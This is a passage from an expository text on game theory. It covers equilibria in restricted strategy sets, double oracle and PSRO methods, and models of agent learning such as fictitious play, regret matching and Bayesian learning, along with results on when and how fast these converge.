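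A modeller can often restore an equilibrium by changing how the agents randomise. In the L and R game, suppose the column player tosses a coin once, before play begins, to decide whether to always play L or always play R. If the row player mixes U and D evenly, neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the column player loses 0.05 on average. The lists, lookup tables and capped automata described earlier each give agents a finite set of strategies, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if agents can draw one strategy at random before play.

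However, the agent then has to remember the result of the draw. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a footballer who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and has to pick again before kicking. The shot fails unless both choices match. The game has no equilibrium if the shooter randomises separately each time, but has one if a single coin toss decides both choices. Tewolde and colleagues rule out this solution for forgetful agents because it gives them a form of memory. They also prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is computationally hard in general, even in two-player zero-sum games where only one player forgets.

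### Searching for profitable strategies outside the set

An equilibrium in a restricted game may exist only because the modeller left out a strategy. To test for this, the modeller can solve the restricted game, look for a best response among all the strategies in the full game, add it to the set and solve again. The search ends when no strategy outside the set earns more than the ones already in it.

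McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, call this the double oracle method because it uses two procedures, one to find each player's best response. They applied it to a robot crossing a building while an opponent hides sensors to detect it. The method starts with one route and one sensor placement. In each round, it adds the best route against the current mixture of placements and the best placement against the current mixture of routes. In a finite zero-sum game like this one, it always ends at an equilibrium of the full game, and the two best responses at each step give upper and lower limits on that game's value. On a 54 by 45 grid with 32 possible placements, it took 15 rounds and 1.9 seconds, compared with 56.8 seconds to solve the full game directly.

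Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the number of rounds the algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the size of the game. For some types of game, this happens only if the algorithm makes unlucky choices between equally good options.

Many games are also too complicated for anyone to calculate an exact best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which instead train a neural network against a mixture of the opponents' current strategies and add the result to the set. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) notes that the trained strategy should perform well but need not be the best possible. A profitable deviation may therefore exist even if training finds none.

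### What the remaining gain measures

PSRO is part of empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which researchers estimate a game's payoffs by simulating a limited set of strategies against each other. In their survey of the field, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, judge a solution by how much a player could still gain by deviating. For each player, this is the highest payoff available in the full game against the others' current strategies, minus the player's current payoff. The remaining gain of the solution is the largest of these differences, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. (The survey calls it regret, a word that also has a different meaning in the study of learning.)

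One of the survey's examples is a series of three auctions with three bidders. Each bidder ignores later auctions and bids a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of the items already won. If the only fractions allowed are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, everyone uses 0.3 in equilibrium and earns about 51.5. A bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.4 earns about 50.5. Everyone using 0.3 is therefore still an equilibrium when 0.4 is also allowed, but a bidder might gain by using a fraction below 0.3 or by taking later auctions into account.

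Adding strategies can increase the remaining gain. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four strategies in which adding them in numerical order gives remaining gains of 3, 4, 5 and 0. Starting from strategy 1, the double oracle method would add strategy 4 next, because it is the best response, and would reach the equilibrium in one step.

A small remaining gain also doesn't mean that the restricted prediction is close to the fully rational one. In the three-rule model of the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to tit for tat is a rule outside the set that defects only in the last round, which gains one point. Once that rule is added, a player can gain one point by defecting a round sooner. If the modeller always selects the most cooperative equilibrium, the remaining gain stays at one point while nine additions move the first defection earlier, until only mutual defection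 is left and each player earns 10 points instead of the 30 originally predicted.

The remaining gain also doesn't measure how much an agent loses because of a restriction. The column player who must play Paper half the time loses 1/6 a round because of the restriction. But if it could drop Paper while the row player's strategy stayed the same, it would earn 1/3, so the remaining gain is 1/2. The restricted equilibrium still holds, because a profitable deviation counts against a model only if the agents it describes could use it, and this model assumes that the column player can't drop Paper. It therefore helps to run the search twice. The first search covers every strategy that respects the agents' limits, and the gain there should be zero. The second covers all strategies, to measure how strong the incentive to escape those limits is.

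If the payoffs come from simulations, the remaining gain is an estimate, and an error of up to e in each payoff can change that estimate by up to 2e. For example, Wellman and colleagues simulated each combination of strategies in a small auction game only 20 times. To judge the uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled the simulation results and recalculated the gain. The recalculated gain averaged 0.24 and was below 0.72 in 95% of cases, while the true gain was 0.01.

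The choice of which payoffs to simulate also matters. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) compares ways to choose them when each round of PSRO can simulate only 5% of them. After twelve rounds on one set of test games, exploitability, a closely related measure, was 0.024 with the paper's own method and 0.113 with uniform sampling. The researchers could measure exploitability against the full game because each player had only 21 strategies. In a game too large for that, a modeller knows only the largest gain the search has found, and a larger one may exist.

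## Choosing what agents remember and how they learn from it

In most models, an agent learns from past rounds which strategy in its limited set to use. The modeller has to decide what the agent observes, how much of it the agent remembers, and how the agent uses those memories to choose. These decisions can easily be inconsistent. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* points out that models of cooperation often let agents recall only the last round while they play, but have them switch strategies as if they remembered every round against every partner.

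### What the agent observes

A learning rule is uncoupled if it uses the agent's own payoffs but not those of others. As Talebi (2013) explains in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, an agent with such a rule knows its own payoff table and sees what the others did, so it can work out what any of its actions would have earned in any past round. A completely uncoupled rule uses only the agent's own past actions and the payoffs it received. An agent with this kind of rule does not need to know that anyone else is playing, but it can learn what an action earns only by taking it.

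Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent that never sees the others' actions but learns after each round the payoff each of its actions would have given. A driver who hears the travel times on every route into town is in roughly this position. Agents that imitate successful players need to see other people's payoffs, so imitation is not uncoupled.

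To compare the rules, suppose an agent has played ten rounds of the coordination game, in which each player earns 2 if both choose s1, 1 if both choose s2, and 0 otherwise. Its opponents chose s2 seven times and then s1 three times. The agent chose s2 every time and earned 7 in total.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Choice in round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last round | Expects the others to repeat their last move | s1 |
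| Fictitious play | Expects the others to follow their average over all ten rounds | s2 |
| Fictitious play with a three-round memory | Expects the others to follow their average over the last three rounds | s1 |
| Adaptive play | Averages four rounds drawn at random from the ten | s1 with probability 1/3 |
| Pattern learning of order 1 | Looks up what has usually followed the others' last move | s1 |
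| Trying each action once | Compares one result from each action | s1 with probability 0.405 |
| Reinforcement | Favours actions that have paid it well | s2 |
| Imitation | Copies the most successful player in view | s1, if it sees a pair who both chose s1 |
| Regret matching | Moves towards actions that would have paid more | s2 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | Mixes reinforcement with what other actions would have paid | Either, depending on its settings |

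### Rules that forecast the others' next move

An agent that best responds to the last round picks the action with the highest payoff against what the others just did. It needs to remember only one round, but a single odd move by someone else can change its choice.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses the whole record. After t rounds, the agent counts how many times, n(a), the others have taken each action a, and calculates the share p(a) = n(a)/t. It then chooses the action s with the highest expected payoff, the sum of p(a) × u(s, a) over all the others' actions, where u(s, a) is what the agent earns from s when the others choose a. In the example, the share of s1 is 0.3, so the agent expects 0.6 from s1 and 0.7 from s2, and stays with s2. If the others choose s1 in round 11, its share rises to 4/11, which is above the one third at which s1 becomes the better choice,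 so the agent switches in round 12.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that fictitious play is equivalent to holding a particular belief about the opponent. The agent is sure that the opponent takes each action with some fixed probability, regardless of history, and estimates that probability from the record. Its initial belief works like imagined rounds added to the record. For example, if the agent starts with one imagined round of s1 and one of s2, the share after ten real rounds is 4/12, exactly one third, so the agent is indifferent. In a short simulation, a starting belief that looks harmless can thus determine what the agent does. When two fictitious players meet, their belief in fixed probabilities is false, because each one's choices depend on the history.

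A modeller can shorten the agent's memory by counting only the last m rounds. In the example, the share of s1 is 3/m for a memory of three to ten rounds. So the agent chooses s1 if it remembers eight rounds or fewer, is indifferent at nine, and chooses s2 at ten.

In adaptive play, the rule that Young (1993) introduced in *The Evolution of Conventions*, different people play the game each time, and each of them knows only part of what happened before. In Bokrantz's summary, a player draws k of the m most recent rounds at random, without drawing any round twice, and best responds to the shares in that sample. If the player draws four of the ten rounds, s1 is the better choice when it appears at least twice, which happens in 70 of the 210 possible samples. If the player draws only two, a single s1 is enough, and 24 of the 45 samples contain one. A smaller sample therefore makes s1 more likely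 here, although the record is the same. Because samples differ, two players with access to the same record may also make different choices. (Young's players occasionally choose by mistake as well, which matters for the long run.)

Fictitious play ignores the order of events. The same seven s2s and three s1s, shuffled, would lead to the same choice. Pattern learning, which Rubinstein uses for the buyers in the pricing model, takes order into account. An agent of order k looks at the last k outcomes, finds every earlier place in the record where the same run occurred, and calculates how often each outcome came next:

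forecast for a = (times a followed this run) / (times anything followed this run)

An agent of order 0 knows only the overall frequencies, as in fictitious play. Rubinstein's example is the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1. Half of the 0s precede another 0 and half precede a 1, and the same is true of the 1s, so agents of order 0 and order 1 always regard the two outcomes as equally likely. An agent of order 2 predicts every outcome, because 0, 0 and 0, 1 always lead to 1, while 1, 1 and 1, 0 always lead to 0. The agent of order 1 never finds this pattern, however long it watches, and an opponent who knows that can exploit the agent.

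In the ten-round history, the others' last move was s1. Both earlier s1s were followed by s1, so an agent of order 1 expects s1 and chooses it. An agent of order 3 finds no earlier run of three s1s, so the modeller has to give it a default forecast. This problem grows quickly with k because two possible outcomes give 2^k runs to learn about, or 1,024 at order 10, and the agent needs to meet each one several times. Rubinstein avoids the problem by assuming that the game lasts long enough for the buyers to learn the exact frequencies.

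A pattern learner's order is also different from its memory length. An agent of order 1 bases its forecast on one outcome, but it needs a long record to estimate what usually follows that outcome. An agent that remembers only one round has no such record.

### Rules that compare what actions have paid

Some agents compare payoffs directly, without forecasting. In a procedure Osborne and Rubinstein proposed in 1998, a newcomer to a population asks one person for each action what they earned from it in a single encounter, then chooses the action that earned the most.

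Suppose 30% of the population chooses s1. The person who tried s1 earned 2 with probability 0.3, in which case the newcomer chooses s1 whatever the other person reports. With probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, both people earned nothing. If the newcomer breaks ties with a coin toss, the total probability of choosing s1 is 0.3 + 0.105 = 0.405, even though s2 is the better choice against this population.

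The procedure is in equilibrium when newcomers choose s1 with a probability equal to its current share, p. They choose it with probability p + p(1 − p)/2, which equals p only when p is 0 or 1. The Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses s1 with probability one third is therefore not an equilibrium of the procedure. Rubinstein notes that in games with at least three actions, some people can keep choosing an action that is never a best response to any belief. This can happen because newcomers judge an action by a single result, and one lucky result can make a bad action look good.

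A reinforcement learner relies on its own experience. In a simple version, the agent keeps a score for each action, adds each payoff to the score of the action that produced it, and chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of the total score. In the example, the payoffs from s2 add up to 7. If both scores started at zero, s1 still has a score of zero, so the agent never tries it. If both started at 1, s2 now has a score of 8 and s1 has a score of 1, so the agent tries s1 with probability 1/9. The agent's payoff was zero in each of the last three rounds, but that doesn't lower the score of s2 in this version. An agent that could see the others' moves would know that s1 would have given a payoff of 2 in each of those rounds.

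Imitation makes up for this lack of experience by letting agents use the experience of others. In *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, Ille places agents on a grid whose opposite edges join, and each agent copies whichever player in its neighbourhood earned the most in the last period. In the example, an agent that sees two neighbours choose s1 in round ten and earn 2 each will copy them. In the two-player version, however, both players earned 0 in that round, so neither has a success to copy.

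Imitators do not need to understand the game, but the people they copy must be in the same position as they are. In Bach or Stravinsky, a player who copies whoever has the highest payoff may be copying someone with the opposite tastes. Block, Fudenberg and Levine (2019), in *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory*, use social information more sparingly. In one version of their model, agents see only how payoffs are distributed across the population, remember only the last period, and compare their own payoff with the distribution to decide when to change their play.

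### Learning from regret

Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing one fixed action throughout. For action j after t rounds, the average regret is

R(j) = [(total j would have earned) − (total the agent did earn)] / t

where the others' moves stay as they were. A no-regret rule guarantees that the highest average regret falls to zero or below as the game goes on, whatever the others do.

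In the example, s1 would have earned 6 and the agent earned 7, so the regret for s1 is −0.1. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's regret matching uses only positive regrets, so the agent has no reason to leave s2. If the others choose s1 again in round 11, s1 would have earned 8 in total against the agent's 7, and the regret becomes 1/11.

How strongly the agent reacts depends on the version of regret matching. In Xu and Zhao's simple version, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. Only s1 has positive regret, so the agent is certain to switch to it. In Talebi's version, the agent considers each alternative to its last action and calculates how much it would have gained on average by playing the alternative every time it played that action. It switches with a probability equal to this gain divided by a constant μ. The constant must be more than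 2M(n − 1), where M is the largest possible payoff and n is the number of actions, so here it must exceed 4. With μ = 5, the agent switches with probability 1/55, or less than 2%. A modeller who reports only that the agents "use regret matching" therefore omits a detail that strongly affects how quickly they change actions.

Multiplicative weights is another no-regret rule, and it makes the sudden switch between actions in fictitious play gradual. The agent gives each action a weight of e^(εS), where S is the total the action would have earned and ε is a learning rate, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. If the totals are 6 for s1 and 7 for s2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the agent chooses s1 with probability 0.38. As the learning rate rises, the probability of choosing s2 approaches 1, and the agent behaves more like one using fictitious play, which always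 chooses s2 here.

The rule also works for an agent that sees only its own payoffs, as long as it divides each payoff by the probability of choosing that action. For example, if the agent takes an action one round in ten, it multiplies the payoff by ten when it does. On average, the action then gets the same credit as if the agent had seen its payoff every round. Unlike the reinforcement learner that never tries s1, this agent doesn't treat an action as bad just because it has little experience with it, but its estimates are much noisier.

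An agent can have no regret even when another strategy would have earned it more, because regret is calculated with the other agents' moves held fixed. Suppose an agent always defects in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. The opponent cooperates once and defects nine times, and the agent earns 13. Always cooperating against that fixed sequence would have earned 3, so the agent has no regret. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have too, and the agent would have earned 30. Xu and Zhao describe a stricter measure, policy regret, which accounts for the opponent's responses. By that measure, the agent's regret is 17 points.

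### Combining the two kinds of learning

A reinforcement learner gives no credit to actions it did not take, whereas a fictitious player gives them full credit. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, built a rule that contains both as special cases. Each action has an attraction, and the agent also keeps an experience weight N, which measures how much its past attractions count. After each round, it updates both:

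N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

new attraction = [φ × N(t − 1) × old attraction + w × payoff] / N(t)

The payoff is what the action earned or would have earned. The weight w is 1 for the action the agent took and δ for every other action. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × attraction), so a higher λ makes the agent more likely to take the most attractive action.

Each parameter answers a separate modelling question:

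- δ sets how much the agent learns from payoffs it missed. At 0 it is a reinforcement learner.
- φ sets how much of the past survives each round. At 1 the agent forgets nothing.
- ρ sets whether attractions accumulate or average out. At 0 they are running totals, and when ρ equals φ they are weighted averages.

With δ, φ and ρ all equal to 1 and no initial experience, the attractions in the example are 0.6 and 0.7, the same as the expected payoffs in fictitious play. A mixed case can favour either strategy. Suppose δ is one half, which is about what Camerer and Ho usually estimated from experiments, and attractions are running totals that start at zero. If the agent forgets nothing, s1 has an attraction of 3 and s2 has 7, so with λ = 1 the agent chooses s1 about 2% of the time. If φ is 0.8 instead, the seven early successes of s2 fade to 2.02, while the three recent missed payoffs give s1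 an attraction of 2.44. The agent now chooses s1 about 60% of the time, so in this example a modest change in forgetting affects its choices more than most changes of learning rule do.

### How much history to keep

If the others don't change how they behave, a longer memory is better because it averages out random variation. Suppose they choose s1 at random half the time, so that s1 earns 1 on average and s2 earns 0.5. An agent that best responds to the last four rounds wrongly chooses s2 whenever it has seen s1 at most once, which happens 31% of the time. With a memory of 40 rounds, it makes the wrong choice about 2% of the time.

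When the others change their behaviour, the old record becomes misleading. If they play s2 for 1,000 rounds and then switch permanently to s1, a fictitious player needs to see 501 rounds of s1 before it switches too, and it earns nothing during them. The agent with a 40-round memory needs 14 rounds, and the one with a four-round memory needs two.

The modeller can give each round a fraction φ of the weight of the round after it, instead of cutting the record off at a fixed point. With φ at 0.8, the last five rounds carry about two thirds of the total weight. Xu and Zhao recommend some form of discounting when changes are abrupt but infrequent, and suggest judging the learner by its regret within each long interval, since no single action may be good for the whole game. They also point out that a short memory may do little harm in such a setting, because a good learner would disregard the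 distant past anyway. People also seem to discount the distant past heavily. In *Recency, Records and Recaps*, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich found that giving people a record of past outcomes did little to help.

The modeller often can't assume that other agents will behave stably, because they are learning too. In simulations of a form of experience-weighted attraction, *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* reports that play tended to settle at a single equilibrium when agents forgot quickly, while long memories could produce cycles or chaos. A long memory is therefore safest when something outside the model, such as a rule or a machine, keeps the other agents' behaviour fixed.

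### Bayesian learning

The rules so far rely on assumptions that are often false, such as that opponents never react to the agent. A fully rational learner instead starts with a probability for each strategy its opponents might be using, including strategies that respond to its own moves. After each round, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each strategy's probability by the chance that the strategy would have produced what just happened, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff over the rest of the game.

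Suppose the agent in the coordination game considers two possibilities equally likely at the start. Either the others choose s1 with probability 0.3 each round, or they begin at random and then repeat their last move with probability 0.9. The first would produce the exact ten-round sequence with probability 0.0022 and the second with probability 0.0215. After seeing this sequence, the agent gives the second a probability of about 0.91, expects s1 next with probability 0.84, and chooses it. A fictitious player with the same record chooses s2 because its model doesn't allow for moves that come in runs.

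Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players eventually predict the course of an infinitely repeated game accurately if their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use. Initially giving those strategies any positive probability is enough. Because each player also chooses optimally, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

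This condition is hard to meet because no belief can prepare a player for every possible opponent. Nachbar shows that any method of forecasting whether an opponent will go left or right fails against some opponent. That opponent goes left whenever the forecast gives left a probability of one half or less, and goes right otherwise, so the forecast is off by at least one half in every round. A learner therefore has to rule some strategies out. Nachbar asks whether players can do this even-handedly and still have their best responses fall among the strategies they thought possible.

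In many games, a player's best response to its beliefs can fall outside the set of strategies that players expect from each other. In repeated matching pennies, for example, player 1 wins a round if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player gives some weight to each of three possibilities: the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. If the other player is using one of these strategies, the learner will come to predict it. But none of the three is a best response to this belief, because a player who expects to learn the other's strategy should plan to exploit what it learns. One best response for player 1 is to open with the side it thinks player 2 is more likely to play, then repeat player 2's first move forever. Player 2 can best respond by opening with the side it thinks player 1 is less likely to play, then playing the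 opposite of player 1's first move forever.

Suppose both players do this, and their initial beliefs lead both to open with heads. From round two on, player 1 always plays heads and player 2 always plays tails. After round two, player 1 has seen a head followed by a tail, which rules out both fixed strategies, so it concludes that player 2 is tossing a coin. Against a fair coin, heads is as good as tails, so player 1 keeps playing heads and keeps losing. Both players have updated correctly and chosen optimally given their beliefs.

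Allowing more strategies does not solve the problem. In matching pennies, every deterministic strategy has a counterpart that beats it in every round. The counterpart is hardly more complicated, since it is the same program with a few lines added to change the output. A player whose strategy is optimal must be convinced that the opponent will not use that counterpart. But if both players apply the same standard of simplicity, the counterpart belongs among the allowed strategies as much as the original does. Nachbar (1997) states that in many repeated games, each player therefore ends up choosing a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games with incomplete information in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

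Nachbar claims only that optimisation and open-mindedness are not enough to guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail. He concludes that some naivety is unavoidable in a theory of learning. This weakens the case for rejecting fictitious play merely because agents who use it hold a false belief about each other, but it doesn't excuse them for missing a cycle that any observer could see.

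In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to predict only opponents who are themselves choosing optimally. An opponent who sets out to beat a given strategy may not be choosing optimally. In the coordination game, an opponent who always chooses s2 against a player committed to s1 earns nothing, so a rational player need not prepare for that opponent. Norman shows that Bayesian learning can lead to equilibrium in many coordination games that Nachbar's result covers. In matching pennies, however, the opponent who wins every round is choosing optimally, so the conflict remains.

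## Where learning from history leads, and how fast

The low road to Nash equilibrium relies on simple learners eventually playing the equilibrium that fully rational players would play from the start. In some kinds of game they do, though often only their average play reaches equilibrium, and sometimes this takes longer than any real interaction would last. In other games, whole classes of learning rules never reach it.

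### Where fictitious play converges

In fictitious play, each player best responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. These frequencies approach Nash equilibrium in two important classes of game. Julia Robinson proved this for two-player zero-sum games in 1951. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved it in 1996 for potential games, in which a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who switches. The coordination game is a potential game because both players always earn the same amount. However, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that convergence can be exponentially slow in potential games.

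The frequencies can approach an equilibrium even if the players never behave as it predicts. Suppose two people walking towards each other earn 1 each if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing if they block each other's way. Ann starts as if she had already seen half a round of "left", and Bob as if he had seen half a round of "right". Ann keeps left, Bob keeps right, and they collide. Each has now seen more of the side they didn't choose, so both switch and collide again, and so on forever. Their frequencies approach half left and half right, a Nash equilibrium in which they would pass safely half the time, but they never pass. A modeller who records each player's frequencies, but not how often each pair of actions occurs, would miss this.

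### Shapley's cycle

In some games even the frequencies never settle. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, trace such negative results back to a game that Shapley published in 1964. With the actions relabelled, its payoffs (Row's first) are:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
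| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Row and Column each choose 1, 2 or 3. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to choose the number after Row's, with 1 following 3. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time and earn 1/3 on average.

Suppose both players start with action 1 and keep their current action when another is equally good. Column sees Row choosing 1 and moves to 2. Row moves to 2 once it becomes Column's most common action. Column then moves to 3 once 2 becomes Row's most common action. Play passes through (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1), then returns to (1,1).

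A player switches only when the opponent has played the new action more often than the previous most frequent one. Each stay at one pair of actions raises the count that a later action must exceed. The first ten stays last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66 and 98 rounds, and in the long run each is about 1.47 times as long as the one before. When a stay ends, it therefore makes up nearly a third of all rounds played so far, so the frequencies keep swinging.

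Fictitious play also cycles in rock-paper-scissors, but the runs grow much more slowly. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. After 900 rounds, the latest run accounts for 59 of them, or less than 7%. After 90,000 rounds, it accounts for less than 1%. Each run changes the frequencies less than the last, so they converge.

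Players can earn more than they would at equilibrium even if their play never converges. In Shapley's cycle, exactly one player earns 1 in every round, so the average payoff per player is 1/2, compared with 1/3 at the equilibrium. The average is higher because the players never reach the three pairs of actions that give both of them nothing.

### How fast fictitious play converges

In a zero-sum game, the usual measure of distance from equilibrium is the gap, the total amount the two players could gain by best responding to each other's past frequencies. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap is about 0.044 after 900 rounds and 0.0044 after 90,000. Making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds, so it shrinks as t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds.

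Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in every zero-sum game. Robinson's argument guarantees only a much slower rate of t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n actions. With ten actions each, making the gap ten times smaller could take up to 10^18 times as long.

The first counterexample to Karlin's conjecture depended on how ties were broken. In 2014, Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan studied a game in which each player picks one of n actions and the row player wins 1 if they match. Several actions are often equally good in this game. If an adversary chooses among them each time, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n), but if each player always breaks ties in the same fixed order, it shrinks at Karlin's rate. So for another decade, it remained possible that only adversarial tie-breaking made convergence slow.

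Wang ruled that out with a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the players spend a long stretch in one copy before moving to the next. The payoffs between copies cancel the progress made in earlier stretches.

Rough arithmetic, ignoring constants, shows the effect. In a million rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the best action's total score grows to about √1,000,000 = 1,000, and dividing by the number of rounds gives a gap of about 0.001. In Wang's game, a million rounds contain about 100 stretches of 10,000 rounds. Each stretch adds about √10,000 = 100 to the score, for a total of about 10,000 and a gap of about 0.01. The gap in Wang's game shrinks as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of rounds.

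In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) show that this construction can be repeated any number of times. They start from rock-paper-scissors and add an action that ends each stretch and two groups of actions that reset the scores. They then enlarge the resulting game in the same way, and so on. For every integer k ≥ 2, this gives a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). They checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

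| Game | Rate | Extra time for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | t^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Wang's game, 10 actions | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 4, 20 actions | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 8, 76 actions | t^(−1/8) | 100 million times |

If agents in the 20-action game took 1,000 rounds to reach a given gap, they would need about ten million rounds to shrink it to a tenth of that size. No single power of t describes how fast the gap shrinks in all zero-sum games.

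These games are carefully designed, and many ordinary ones may well converge at Karlin's rate, but nobody has found a general way to tell which do. Flat frequencies don't show that a simulation has reached equilibrium, because in a slow game they look flat long before they are close to it. A modeller can easily check by calculating the gap.

### Why uncoupled rules fail in some games

Shapley's cycle shows that fictitious play does not converge to Nash equilibrium in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule in a very large class converges to it in every game. Under these rules, each player adjusts its strategy smoothly and without randomness, using only everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs. The proof relies on the rules being uncoupled, meaning that no player uses the others' payoffs, and does not assume that the players try to do well.

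One version of the proof uses three players in a ring, each of whom has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. A player earns an amount a for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the opposite mismatch, and nothing for a match. Each player has its own a, close to 1. If all three are exactly 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to mix evenly. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, set out the argument in steps that come down to the following:

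1. Raise player 1's a to 1.1. In the new equilibrium, player 2 has to keep player 1 indifferent, so player 2 chooses its first action with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. The other two still mix evenly.
2. Player 2's own payoffs have not changed, and an uncoupled rule cannot use player 1's. If the rule holds player 2 still at 0.524 in the new game, it must also do so in the original game when the other two mix evenly.
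3. Other values of a give the same result for every probability near one half. In the original game, player 2 therefore has no direct tendency to return to one half after drifting away from it. Neither do players 1 and 3.
4. Near the equilibrium, a 3 × 3 matrix describes how each player's rate of change depends on everyone's displacement. By step 3, its diagonal entries are all zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. The equilibrium can attract play in the sense the theorem requires only if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, which is then impossible.

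At an equilibrium like this one, each player's mixture depends on a neighbour's preferences. The players don't know those preferences, so they don't have enough information to steer towards the equilibrium. If they were already in it, they could recognise it, because each would find that it could not gain by switching.

### How memory and randomness help

The proof covers rules that respond only to the current strategies, and it does not extend to all agents with memory. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), showed that remembering two rounds and experimenting at random is enough to reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, if the game has one. In their rule, an agent repeats its action if everyone made the same moves in both of the last two rounds and its own move was a best response. Otherwise it chooses at random. Once the players play an equilibrium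 twice in a row, they keep playing it.

This is a blind search, and it slows sharply as the game grows. If ten players each choose between two actions at random and only one of the 1,024 combinations is an equilibrium, they have about one chance in a million of playing it in both of two given rounds.

Agents can also remember more than their current strategy in a smoother way, for example by tracking the trend in their payoffs. If such an agent drifts away from equilibrium, the others respond, its payoffs change, and it can react to that change. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that for any isolated equilibrium in which every player mixes all its actions, some uncoupled rule of this kind leads to it from nearby starting points. (The proof also needs a mild technical condition that almost all games meet.)

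But the right rule depends on the game. They also construct pairs of games for which no single rule can learn the mixed equilibria of both. For some equilibria, the extra memory has to be inherently unstable, so that it would drift off in a constant environment, which is hard to defend as a description of natural learning. A modeller who picks one of these rules because it converges has used knowledge of the game that the agents aren't supposed to have.

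Slow search is a problem for all uncoupled rules, not just those people have tried. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved a lower limit on the number of rounds these rules need, even if they are random and have memory. (Rubinstein here is the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein, not the economist Ariel Rubinstein.) Players who know only their own payoffs can learn about each other's only by watching moves, so they need at least roughly as many rounds as the amount of information they must exchange. With n players and two actions each, the number of rounds needed to reach even an approximate equilibrium grows exponentially with n. With two players and N actions each, it grows at least as a power of N.

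### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

A rule that isn't uncoupled can use every player's payoffs, but it may still not reach equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found a game in which no such rule leads to equilibrium from every starting point, provided the rule is continuous, deterministic and depends only on current strategies. The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all strategies doesn't, drawing the whole space onto the loop would tear it, which a continuous rule can't do. Some starting points must therefore lead somewhere else. For some games with similar payoffs, the same is true of approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. This holds for amounts up to about 0.09 when payoffs run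 from 0 to 1.

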